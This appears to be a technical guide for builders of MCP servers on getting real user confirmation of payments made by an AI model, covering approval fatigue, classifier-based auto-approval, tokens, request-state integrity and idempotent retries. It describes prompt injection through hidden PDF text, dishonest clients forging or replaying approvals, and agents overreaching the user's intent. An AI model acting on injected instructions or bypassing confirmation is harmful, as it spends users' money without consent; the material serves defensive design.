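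Developers admit to similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that the agent wrote. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, including MCP servers, which 36% often approved this way.

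Telling people about the danger may not help much. In the same survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the changes to their code line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that code changes give people something concrete to check, which is also a reason to put the amount and the account in Maya's question.

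Asking users fewer questions may not make them better at refusing actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 approved 40.3% of the seven. In another group, a language model let harmless actions through and passed on ten, including all seven that went too far, and participants approved 46.1% of the seven. People in the last group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant asked them about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of the requests.

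The groups with fewer prompts therefore didn't use the saved effort to refuse more. The comparison with the rule-writers is imperfect, because their rules determined which requests they saw and the experiment assigned some late recruits only to that group. A session of about 11 minutes with eighteen prompts also can't show what happens after a full day. Some of these approvals may have been genuine consent to a helpful extra. For example, all 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes.

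Software that learns from approvals should account for the reasons behind them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than preference. If Maya has approved 40 payments in a row, neither her client nor the server should treat that as evidence that she wants the next one to go through without a question.

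### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Some developers of coding agents let software answer most of these prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of OpenAI's Codex previously had to choose between frequent interruptions and full access with less oversight. A separate agent now approves or denies actions that would leave Codex's sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works.

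Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a language model that judges risky tool calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. Weng also doesn't trust the agent's text, for much the same reason. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, who had caught 13.6%. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Server builders can therefore expect fewer users to see a permission prompt from the client before a call arrives.

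The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. These were mistakes about the user's intent, which the accounts server needs to establish.

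The programmer Simon Willison objects to the whole approach, arguing that protection that relies on AI is non-deterministic. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox works well for code on a laptop, but it can't determine whether Maya should pay Norte, because the assistant needs permission to make payments to do its job.

The disagreement depends partly on which human the classifier replaces. It outperformed people who click through prompts, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier can only estimate whether Maya would agree, and a payment she hasn't mentioned needs her actual agreement. The server should therefore ask her about a payment even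 if a classifier has already allowed the call.

### Measuring whether people read the question

A company can repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by seeding altered requests among the real ones. Staff should know that tests will happen but not when. In MCP, the server can run such a test inside an ordinary payment:

1. The server picks a payment call at random and changes one detail in the question, such as 1,850 euros to 18,500 or Norte to another supplier. A careful reader must be able to spot the change. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so a missed change there may say more about the question than about the reader.
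2. It records in the request state that this question is a test, and encrypts that record so that the client can't read it.
3. When the answer comes back, the server pays nothing, whatever Maya chose. It replies with a new question that explains the test and shows the real payment.
4. The company counts how many altered requests people approved. It also counts how many genuine ones they refused, because someone who refused everything would get a perfect score on the altered requests.

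A run without a single mistake still leaves some uncertainty. If people approve altered requests at a true rate of *p* and their answers are independent, the chance that they approve none out of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 altered requests this gives 4.9%, so if staff approve none of them, the company can be 95% confident that the true approval rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same answer. A single approval among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. To lower it to 1%, staff would have to refuse all of 299 altered requests.

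The calculation assumes independent answers, so 60 answers from Maya describe only Maya, and 60 from three colleagues are weaker evidence about the company's staff than 60 from different people. When half the requests are altered, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people also learn to expect altered requests. Altering one request in 50 is closer to normal work, but 60 tests then require 3,000 requests, which would take 75 working days at a company that confirms 40 payments a day.

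A much smaller trial, with only a handful of requests, is enough to expose a confirmation that nobody reads. If Maya's colleagues were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of refusing five altered requests in a row. The pattern of mistakes can also suggest a remedy. If people catch a wrong supplier but miss an extra zero, the server could ask them to type the amount instead of only pressing a button.

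## What a reply through the client says about who answered

Someone other than Maya could read the server's question carefully and answer it. A colleague at her laptop might check the amount and the account number, then approve a payment that Maya never wanted. The server needs separate evidence of who answered, and so far it has only the access token that came with the call.

### What a three-hour-old token shows

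Suppose Maya signed in at 09:00 and the authorization server issued a token that lasts until 17:00. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, defines a common format for such tokens. The main contents of Maya's might be:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "aud": "https://accounts.example.com/",
  "sub": "u-20931",
  "client_id": "desk-assistant",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:pay",
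  "auth_time": 1791363600,   // 09:00, Maya signed in
  "iat": 1791363600,         // 09:00, token issued
  "exp": 1791392400          // 17:00, token expires
}
```

At noon she goes to lunch and leaves the laptop unlocked. Her colleague asks the assistant to pay Norte, and the client sends the call with the 09:00 token. The server checks the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry time, and every check passes. The server then sends its question, the colleague presses "Submit", and the client resends the call with the same token.

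The server can conclude from this that the client may act for account u-20931 within the permissions Maya granted at 09:00, but it can't conclude anything about who is at the keyboard at noon. As *OAuth is Not Authentication* explains, an access token represents permission that a user delegated to an application, and the user may not be present when the application uses it. In the *Session Management* chapter of its rules for government systems, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute, NIST, forbids a service to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left.

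A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't make Maya sign in again. Clients often hold a refresh token, a second credential that they exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. If Maya's client does this at 11:55, the new token's issue time ("iat") is 11:55, so the token looks fresh. In Bertocci's format, the sign-in time ("auth_time") stays at 09:00 however often the client refreshes. A server should use that field to check when Maya last signed in, although the field is optional and may be missing.

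An inactivity timeout would limit the problem on an ordinary website. An older edition of NIST's *Session Management* measures idle time from the user's last interaction with the session, and gives lunch as its example of when someone else might take over a machine. A server that counts tool calls as interaction loses this protection, because an assistant that checks for new invoices every five minutes would keep the session active through lunch.

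A program such as a nightly import job can obtain a token with its own credentials, without any user involved. In Bertocci's format, the "sub" field of that token identifies the program. The server shouldn't accept a confirmation under such a token, because the subject isn't a person who could have agreed. Bertocci also warns authorization servers not to let programs choose their own identifiers freely, because a malicious program could pick the identifier of a user with wide permissions.

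Otsuka and colleagues describe the "act" (actor) claim, which lets a token identify Maya's account in "sub" and the assistant in "act". The server's log can then distinguish payments the assistant made for Maya from payments she made herself on the website. It still can't show whether Maya was present when the assistant made a payment. An accurate log entry for the lunchtime payment would read "client acting for u-20931 returned accept". An entry that read "Maya approved" would mislead an investigator.

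### Identity that the client supplies

The Model Context Protocol's rule against relying on unverified identity from the client covers whatever the user types, as in its example "I am joe@example.com", so a builder who asks for a name to go with the "accept" should not rely on the answer. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025), the proposal that introduced URL mode, also gives user input as an example of untrusted input from the client.

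The rule allows a server to ask for an email address. The accounts server may ask Maya where to send the receipt and send it to the address she gives, but it would break the rule if it used that address to decide whose money to spend.

A user field that the client fills in automatically has the same weakness. Suppose the client adds this to every call:

```json
"_meta": {"com.example/user": "maya@example.com"}
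```

The client can put any address in the user field, even though the field looks more official than a typed sentence. Builders are most likely to rely on it when the credential doesn't name a person. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. Every employee's call then comes from the same account, and the user field may be all that distinguishes Maya from Tomas. A company that controls every client might accept that for its own records, but anyone else who obtains the key can also enter "maya@example.com".

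### Asking for something that only Maya should have

The form could instead ask the person for proof of identity. A name is the weakest proof, because a colleague who wants to impersonate Maya can type hers, but it does catch honest mix-ups. If Tomas sits down at a shared computer and types "Tomas", the server can detect that he is using Maya's account by accident.

A PIN is better evidence of who answered, because the colleague probably doesn't know it. But the form passes the PIN to the client, which can keep a copy and approve later payments without the user. If the PIN ends up in the conversation history, the model could also supply it. In any case, MCP bans using forms to request secrets such as PINs.

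A one-time code from an app on Maya's phone can't be reused later, because the server accepts each code only once and for a short time. If she took her phone to lunch, the colleague can't answer. But a dishonest client can still misuse a code as soon as she enters it. It could show her "Enter your code to view open invoices" and attach the code to a payment of 18,500 euros. Some banks reduce this risk by texting the code with a description of the payment and accepting it only for that payment. This works only if Maya reads the message and her texts don't also appear on the laptop. The ban on secrets in forms covers these codes too, because they authorise transactions.

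The server could also require stronger proof from the client. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties the access token to a private key that the client keeps. The client signs each request with that key, so a token copied from a log is useless on another machine. This prevents many uses of stolen tokens, but the key belongs to the client software. *OAuth Tokens and Security*, a set of developer notes, says that DPoP assumes one key per client instance. When the colleague uses Maya's client, it signs his requests with the same key as hers.

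### The relay argument

All of these checks fail against a dishonest client because it can produce a valid reply itself. The client holds a token, perhaps a key, and its stored data, and it receives the server's question and everything Maya types in reply. A reply that the client can work out from this information can't show that Maya answered, because the client could send it at any time. Adding fields the client can fill in doesn't help, and neither does encrypting the connection, because the client is at one end of it.

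The colleague at the laptop can produce any reply that needs only the laptop and what he knows, so a PIN may stop him even though it wouldn't stop the client. A builder should decide which of the two to guard against before choosing a check. For software that a company installs and manages, someone else at the keyboard may be the more realistic danger. The builder of a public server that accepts any client has to consider both.

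### A proof that the client can carry but not make

The relay argument doesn't apply to a reply that requires something outside the client's control. A digital signature can meet that condition:

1. The server generates a random value, called a challenge, and records which account and payment it belongs to. It sends the challenge to the client.
2. The client passes the challenge to a device that holds Maya's private key, such as her phone or a security key.
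3. The device asks Maya for a PIN or fingerprint, then signs the challenge.
4. The client returns the signature to the server.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key that Maya registered earlier. It won't accept the same challenge again.

The client sees both the challenge and the signature, but neither helps it sign a different challenge. Passkeys use this method.

Whether the signature identifies anyone depends on how the key is stored and what the device requires before it signs. If the client can read the key from a file, or the device signs whenever software asks, the client can sign without Maya. If the device requires only a touch, the colleague can sign with a security key Maya left plugged in. The older edition of NIST's guidance addresses that case at its higher levels of assurance by requiring a memorised secret or a biometric check along with the physical device,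 to establish that the person is present and not just the device.

Key registration needs the same care, because if the access token is enough to register a new public key for Maya's account, a dishonest client can register its own key and sign everything with it.

With these precautions, the signature shows that someone able to unlock Maya's key used it to sign this challenge. It doesn't show what that person thought they were approving, since the client could have described the payment falsely.

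Who can make the proof matters more than the route the answer takes. A web page with only a "Yes" button reaches Maya out of band, but the colleague can press the button in her open browser, and so can an agent that controls the browser. The signature can still identify her even though it travels in-band, through a client the server doesn't trust.

MCP doesn't define a form field for such a signature. Otsuka and colleagues list identity as outside MCP's scope by design. A company that writes both client and server could pass the challenge and the signature as text, but an ordinary client would just show Maya a string of random characters and an empty box. The builder would also have to consider whether a signature that authorises a payment counts as a credential that forms may not request.

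### Signing every message: aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses cryptography to identify who wrote each user message to an agent. It is a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a misled agent can't change the gateway's rules.

Each user has a secret key *k*. When Maya sends a message, software computes an HMAC, a short code that nobody can produce without the key:

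$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{user},\ \text{session},\ \text{hash of the message},\ \text{nonce},\ \text{time})$$

The gateway rejects the message if its time falls outside the allowed window (300 seconds by default), if the code doesn't match, or if the nonce, a single-use random value, has appeared before. An accepted message becomes the session's active message for a limited time, and the agent must include that message's identifier with every tool call. The gateway then applies the rules for the user's role, such as which tools she may use and whom she may write to.

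An attacker can hide text in a supplier's PDF saying that Maya approved a payment, but can't pass it off as a message from her without her key. However, the code covers only what she typed. If she writes "Summarise this PDF" and the hidden text makes the agent call the payment tool, the call arrives with the identifier of a genuine message from her. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on Maya's own account then constrain the agent.

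The largest experiment tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call even once. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. When the gateway was in place, it blocked every dangerous call. This result is little evidence about identity, because the experiment registered the caller as someone who wasn't allowed to use those tools. As Kodathala notes, a rule denying a tool unsurprisingly blocks calls to it.

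A comparison on nine cases from an earlier study of attacks on agents is more informative. The full system blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, the attacker pretended to be the owner and used tools that the owner was allowed to use, so the server had to identify who was asking. A version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. The two partial versions imitate the logic of competing systems; Kodathala didn't run the competitors' own code.

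In a banking benchmark, the test closest to Maya's situation, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that served the attacker. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Knowing the user's identity couldn't help, because the injected instructions ran under the user's own account.

Where the signing software runs determines whether the client can reach Maya's key. The design assumes that keys stay secret, and its Python library signs messages on the client side. If she types into a separate chat program while the agent runs on another machine, a compromised agent cannot access her key. But Maya uses one application on her laptop for both the chat and the agent. If that application also holds the key, it can sign messages she never wrote, and the relay argument applies. The lunchtime colleague could also get valid signatures, since Kodathala describes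 no PIN or fingerprint check before the software signs.

The gateway keeps a copy of every key, because checking an HMAC requires the same key as making one. Its operator could therefore forge a message from Maya, and its records wouldn't settle a dispute between her and the operator. Kodathala recommends a separate private key for each user where that matters, though this means more key management and slower messages.

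### When several people share an agent

Suppose Maya, Tomas and the finance director share a chat channel with the assistant. PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* describes two ways to give such an assistant access.

In one design, everyone in the channel uses the agent's own account. The server receives the same subject in every token, whoever asked, so it can't use the token to identify who agreed to a payment. An employee who isn't allowed to pay invoices on the website could get one paid by asking the agent. In the other design, the agent acts with the permissions of the person it is working for and switches permissions when someone else takes over. Approvals also belong to individuals, so "always allow" from Maya wouldn't cover a request from Tomas. PromptQL, which sells the second design, argues for it. Its case is convincing at least for payments, because a company investigating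 a payment needs to know which employee's authority the agent used.

Even when each user has a separate token, the client still decides which user to attribute a reply to. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to pay Norte, the server's question appears in the channel, and Tomas presses "Approve". If the client resends the call with Maya's token, the server can't tell that Tomas answered. The client should therefore show the question only to Maya. If the company wants the finance director to approve large payments, the server needs an answer from the director's own account and a rule that lets one person approve another's request.

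The aiAuthZ paper is inconsistent about this situation. In one passage, Kodathala treats whoever sent the latest verified message as the session's active user. If Tomas asked for a payment that only Maya may make, and Maya then wrote "Back from lunch", the agent's next call would count as hers. Another passage ties each session to the first person who sends a verified message and rejects everyone else. That prevents the mix-up, but the three colleagues would then need separate sessions.

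Other people's words can influence a call even when it carries the right token. The agent reads the whole thread, so if Tomas writes "Norte has a new bank account", his message may affect a payment the agent makes for Maya. A question built from the server's own records protects her here too.

PromptQL proposes that a scheduled job running overnight should carry the identity of the person who set it up. The server can then apply that person's permissions, but the person is probably asleep, so the job should leave any payment that needs confirmation pending until morning.

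## Tying the answer to one account, one request and a time limit

The server can check which question an answer belongs to, even if it can't identify who pressed the button. According to the proposal that removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the session implicitly linked each answer to its question in earlier versions.

Sessions worked badly for services that run on many machines. Machine A would send the question and wait, but a load balancer might deliver Maya's answer to machine B, which had no record of the call. To prevent this, the machines could share a database, or the load balancer could send each user back to the same machine. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the July design rejects both options as too burdensome for simple tools, partly because a user might take days to answer or never answer.

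In the July version, any machine can handle the new call that brings the answer, because the request state carries the information the server needs to keep between calls. The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed the identifier that URL-mode questions used to carry, so a server that needs one must now put its own in the request state.

A client holding the request state could edit it, keep it for a week or attach it to a different call. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires servers to treat the state as attacker-controlled, and to reject altered state whenever it influences authorization, access to resources or business logic. The specification doesn't prescribe a format for the state. Before its release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned in *The New MCP Specification* that each server's developers would therefore have to build the protection themselves.

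### Changing the file list after the user agrees

The Model Context Protocol post about the May release candidate shows a server asking "Delete 3 files?" with this request state:

```
eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=
```

The string looks encrypted, but it is only base64, a way of writing data as plain text that anyone can reverse. It decodes to:

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
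```

Suppose a developer copies the example and writes a server that deletes whatever files the returned state lists. The user agrees to delete a, b and c. Before resending the call, the client replaces the "h" in "WyJh" with a "4". The list now reads x, b and c, and the server deletes x, which the user never agreed to delete. The question gave only the number of files, so it fits the altered list too.

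*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the client changes the step from 1 to 2 and replaces the list with a system file, "/etc/passwd". The server then resumes after the confirmation step as if the user had agreed. If the server checked the user's permissions only in step 1, the client has bypassed that check too.

An integrity code prevents both changes. The server computes an HMAC over the state with a secret key *k* and sends the two together:

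$$\text{request state} = \text{data} \;\Vert\; \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{data})$$

When the state comes back, the server recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received. Changing even one character of the data makes the codes differ, and the client can't compute a new code without the key. Authenticated encryption gives the same protection and also hides the data from the client, as the seeded tests described earlier require.

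### Building the state for Maya's payment

At 10:00 the accounts server asks Maya whether to pay Norte Ltd 1,850 euros. Before encrypting it, the server builds this state:

```jsonc
{
  "account": ["https://login.example.com/", "u-20931"],
  "expires": 1791367800,     // 10:10
  "method":  "tools/call",
  "tool":    "pay_invoice",
  "payment": "<SHA-256 digest of the payment details>",
  "id":      "T4mZ8vKc1RwY6nLe0JxHsA"
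}
```

- **Account.** The server copies the issuer and subject from the access token. It needs both because two authorization servers could use the same subject for different people. It shouldn't copy the token itself, which the client may replace with a fresh one while Maya is reading.
- **Expiry.** The server sets the time and later checks it against its own clock, so a wrong clock on Maya's laptop doesn't matter.
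- **Method and tool.** These stop the client from using the state with another kind of request, or with a tool that cancels invoices.
- **Payment.** A digest is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the digest, and finding different data with the same digest is infeasible. The state needs only the digest because the client sends the arguments again anyway.
- **Identifier.** The server generates 128 random bits for each question and uses them to recognise a second use of the same state.

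The proposal for the new design required servers to bind any user-specific data in the state to that user. The final Model Context Protocol specification requires the integrity code but only recommends the account, expiry and request checks. A server can therefore conform to the specification and still accept Maya's approval from another account. For payments, a builder should treat all of these checks as required.

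### Five retries

The client now sends the call back with "accept". In each of these five versions, it returns the state exactly as it received it:

| Retry | What the server finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, nothing changed | Every check passes | Pays 1,850 euros |
| 10:02, amount changed to 18,500 euros | The payment digest differs | Refuses |
| 10:02, with Tomas's access token | The token's subject isn't u-20931 | Refuses |
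| 10:14, nothing changed | The state expired at 10:10 | Refuses |
| 10:03, an exact copy of the first retry | Its own records show that it has used this identifier | Doesn't pay again |

The integrity code is valid in all five cases because the client never altered the state. The code stops the client from changing the fields used to catch the second, third and fourth retries. Without it, the client could move the expiry to midnight or replace the digest with one for 18,500 euros.

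No field can detect the fifth retry by itself, because the retry copies a request the server has already acted on. The integrity code shows that the server made this state and that nobody has changed it since, but that is also true of a copy. The account, payment details and expiry all match too. The server can tell the second request from the first only by checking its record of what it has already done. The specification therefore requires servers to enforce single use themselves wherever an action must happen at most once.

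The server should check for earlier use of the identifier and record it in one step. If two copies arrive together on different machines, and each machine checks before either has recorded the identifier, both will pay. A database column that accepts each identifier only once prevents this, because the second insertion fails. The server should also record the identifier when Maya declines, so that a faulty client can't resend the same state with "accept" before it expires.

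A client can also leave out the state and put an "accept" in its first call. The Model Context Protocol guide for Python includes a handler that asks which region a new database should use. The handler checks only whether an answer is present, so it would accept one before asking the question. That is harmless for a region, but a payment server written the same way would skip its confirmation. The code in Model Context Protocol's *request_state* verifies the state only if the client sends one, so a handwritten handler has to require the state with any answer.

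### What the libraries protect

The standard server class in the Python library encrypts the state by default and checks the account, expiry, method, tool and arguments. It doesn't check whether the state has already been used. Anyone using the library's low-level server class has to switch the protection on.

Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, the reference for the TypeScript library, describes an optional HMAC tool. Without it, the library does not protect the state, and even with it, the client can read the state. The builder can bind the state to other values, but the sample code uses only the method and the client's identifier, which identifies the application rather than the user. If Maya and Tomas use the same assistant, both may have the same client identifier, and the third retry would pass. The builder should use the issuer and subject instead of the client identifier,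 and add the tool name and payment digest.

Hertel's *RequestStateCodec* documents a PHP tool that checks only the integrity code and the expiry. The C# examples in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)* use plain strings such as "awaiting-answer" as the state. Every user gets the same string, and any client could send it without having received a question.

Each machine that might receive the retry needs the same secret key. By default, the Python library generates a key when the program starts and doesn't share it with the other machines. With four machines and a load balancer that picks one at random, three out of four answers would fail. The guide reports that this mismatch between machines' keys, or a restart between the question and the answer, causes more rejections than attacks do.

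The library returns the same message for every failure, "Invalid or expired requestState", and logs the reason. That gives an attacker no hints, but someone who took 11 minutes to find an invoice has to start again. A builder who writes the checks by hand could instead reject the old state and ask a new question. If the amount had changed, Maya would then see "Pay €18,500.00 to Norte Ltd?" and could refuse.

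The server could also keep these details in its own database and give the client only a random reference. Körbächer recommends this when the state is too large or too sensitive to send, but finds self-contained state simpler for short workflows. The accounts server needs a database anyway to enforce single use. With sealed state, it writes a row only when someone answers, while a reference requires a row for every question. Both designs need the same checks on the account, expiry and payment.

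### Which details the digest should cover

The specification recommends a digest of the request's "salient" parameters but doesn't define "salient". One test is whether Maya would want to be asked again if the value changed after she agreed. She would for the amount, the currency or the account that pays, but not for an argument that sets the language of the receipt. The Python library includes every argument in the digest, which is the safer default. An unnecessary question takes Maya a few seconds, but an argument left out of the digest could change the payment. For example, a developer might add an optional "pay_from" argument and forget to include it in the digest. The client could then switch the payment to the payroll account after Maya had agreed.

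The server should compute the digest from the full payment record it used to write the question, including details it looked up, such as Norte's bank account. If someone edits that account in the server's records at 10:01, the resent arguments and their digest would be the same, but the money would go to a different account. When the answer arrives, the server builds the full record again and compares the digests.

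The Python library compares the wording of certain questions between rounds, so its guide warns against building a message from a value that changes constantly, such as a timestamp or a live exchange rate. The wording would differ each time, and the server would keep asking until the client gave up. For a payment in dollars, the accounts server could fix a rate, include it in the state and honour it until the state expires.

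The server must also write the details in the same form each time. It should convert "1850", "1850.0" and "1850.00" to 185,000 cents before computing the digest, and put the fields in a fixed order. The fields also need names or separators. If the server simply joins the invoice number and the amount, invoice 4417 for 1850 and invoice 441 for 71850 both become "44171850" and produce the same digest.

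### How long an answer should live

The Python, TypeScript and PHP libraries default to a limit of 600 seconds. The limit starts when the question is asked, so it has to give Maya time to read the form and perhaps find the paper invoice. After she agrees, an honest client normally sends her answer at once, but a dishonest client could hold it until just before the limit expires.

Ten minutes seems reasonable for Maya's payment. A one-minute limit would mostly expire on people who read the request carefully. With a one-day limit, she might approve a payment in the morning and have it run in the evening, after the company's balance or Norte's bank details have changed. A long limit also gives other people more time to use a copy of the state. Körbächer warns that clients may keep copies in logs and tool-call records, even though clients aren't supposed to read the state's contents.

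In Python, the limit applies to each round, so each new question restarts it. A client that allows ten rounds could keep one call going for over an hour and a half. To limit the time for the whole payment, the server should record in the state when it asked the first question.

Some approvals take longer than the time limit allows. If the finance director has to approve a payment and is away until Thursday, the server should save the payment as a draft and ask a new question when she returns, instead of issuing a state that lasts until then. The new question can show the current balance and bank details.

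### Sending the payment again after a timeout

Suppose the server pays Norte at 10:02, but the network fails before the result reaches the client, so the client can't tell whether the payment went through. If the client resends the same request, the server finds the identifier in its records and doesn't pay again. The server should return the original result rather than a bare error such as "already used", because the model might treat that error as a failed payment and start a new one.

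An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", so builders have to provide it. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises them to check for an existing result before acting and return it if there is one.

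*Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) shows how to handle repeated requests to tools that open and read datasets. The server saves the change and its reply in a single database transaction, so it can't save one without the other. If the same caller repeats a request with the same key and input, the server returns the saved reply. If the input is different, the server returns a conflict error.

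Maya's payment is harder because the bank is outside the accounts server's database. The server can save the identifier first and then give it to the bank:

```python
answers.insert(id=state["id"], status="sending")   # fails if the id exists
result = bank.pay(payment, idempotency_key=state["id"])
answers.update(id=state["id"], status="done", result=result)
```

If the server crashes after the first line, it has a record that a payment may be under way. If the bank recognises repeated keys, the server can safely resend the instruction with the same key. Otherwise, it must check with the bank what happened before trying again.

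After a timeout, the agent may also make a new tool call. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) explains that the model reasons again after an error and may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field. The new call leads to a new question with a new identifier, so the single-use check doesn't detect the repeat. The same happens if the client resends the old request after 10:10 and has to start over.

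The server also needs to check the invoice itself. If its records show that it paid invoice 4417 at 10:02, it can say so without asking Maya anything. Some payments, such as a €50 transfer to a colleague, have no invoice number, and two identical transfers may both be intentional. The server can then mention the earlier transfer when it asks for confirmation: "You sent Tomas €50.00 three minutes ago. Send another €50.00?"

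### Who can still pass these checks

The colleague who uses Maya's laptop at lunchtime still passes every check if he answers within ten minutes, because the state ties the answer to her account and not to a person.

A dishonest client can't use Maya's approval of 1,850 euros to pay 18,500, but it can make a new call for 18,500 euros, receive a valid state for that amount and send the "accept" itself.

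## Sending the user to a browser and checking that it is the same user

URL mode keeps the user's answer away from the client, because the user gives it on a web page.

Suppose Maya's company opens an account at a second bank, and she asks the assistant to import its transactions. The accounts server needs the bank's permission to read them. When the client calls the import tool, the server replies:

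```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "link_bank": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "url",
          "url": "https://accounts.example.com/connect/Vt5qLr8NwYb2",
          "message": "Connect your new bank to import its transactions."
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.c93HdA"
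  }
}
```

The rest of the exchange goes like this:

1. The client shows Maya which server is asking, the message and the full address, and asks whether to open it.
2. She agrees. The client opens the address in her browser and resends the tool call with an "accept".
3. The page on the accounts server sends her browser on to the bank, where she signs in and approves the access.
4. The bank sends her browser back to the accounts server with a code. The server exchanges the code for an access token for the bank.
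5. The server stores the bank's token under Maya's account and returns the transactions to the client.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client must never open the address without the user's explicit consent. It should highlight the domain, because "accounts.example.com.attacker.example" belongs to whoever owns "attacker.example". It should also warn about Punycode, an encoding for domain names with non-Latin letters, some of which look just like Latin ones. The client must not fetch the page in advance, even for a preview, because a hostile server could use the client to send requests to machines inside the company's network.

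The client also has to open the page so that neither it nor the model can see the contents. The specification allows iPhone apps to use SFSafariViewController, a browser window whose contents the app can't see, but not WKWebView, which the app controls. A dishonest client can ignore this rule, and the server may have no way to detect it.

Only the "url" field may hold a link for the user to open. Barbettini and Dawson explain that a client can then refuse to display clickable links in forms, so a hostile server can't use a form to avoid the consent step.

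### What "accept" means in URL mode

In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. The client may send "accept" while Maya is still looking at the bank's sign-in page.

This matters if the server uses URL mode to confirm the Norte payment. The server's own page would show the amount, the payee and a "Pay" button, and only pressing that button would confirm the payment. If a developer reused the form-mode code, which pays on "accept", the server would pay Norte before Maya had read the page.

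The request state can't contain the outcome, because the server wrote the state before Maya opened the page. It can contain an identifier that the server uses to look up the outcome in its own database. If there is no outcome yet, the server can keep the resent call waiting for a while or reply with the same question again. Waiting works better for clients whose library stops after ten rounds, because a client that retried every second would use up all ten before Maya had time to enter her card details.

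The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol let the server notify the client when the user had finished. The maintainers removed this notice in July 2026 because a client now learns the outcome by retrying the call. A client written for the older version may wait for a notice that is no longer sent, so clients should let the user retry or cancel manually. The Agent Client Protocol kept the notice.

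### Why forms may not ask for passwords and keys

The Model Context Protocol's ban on secrets in forms covers anything that would "grant access or authorize transactions", including passwords, API keys, access tokens and card details.

A client may log what the user types into a form or add it to the conversation, where the model can read it. Hidden text in a supplier's PDF could then cause the agent to send Maya's bank password to someone else. If she types the password on a web page instead, the model never receives it and so can't leak it.

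In Maya's case the secret is the bank's access token. MCP forbids the client from signing in at the bank and passing the token to the accounts server. It also forbids the accounts server from presenting Maya's existing token to the bank. Barbettini's *URL Elicitation deep dive* describes two trust boundaries, one between the client and the server and one between the server and the outside service. The client holds a token for the accounts server, and the accounts server holds a token for the bank.

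A dishonest client can still call the accounts server's tools and use whatever bank access those tools offer, but it can't take the bank's token and use it elsewhere.

When a client supports only forms, the server must not substitute a form for the browser. The Agent Client Protocol explicitly requires the agent to find another safe route or let the operation fail.

### Alice's link and Bob's bank account

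When a browser opens the link, the request doesn't include the access token, because the client holds it. The server looks up the random code at the end of the address and finds that it made the link for account u-20931. This shows whom the link was for, but anyone with the address can open it.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes an attack that uses this gap. Alice and Bob both have genuine accounts on the accounts server, and the server's builder has taken a shortcut by sending users straight to the bank:

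```
https://bank.example/authorize?client_id=accounts-server
    &redirect_uri=https://accounts.example.com/callback
    &scope=transactions:read
    &state=xyz789
```

The "state" in this address is an OAuth value, separate from MCP's request state. The accounts server generates it, the bank returns it with the code, and the accounts server uses it to match the code to its request.

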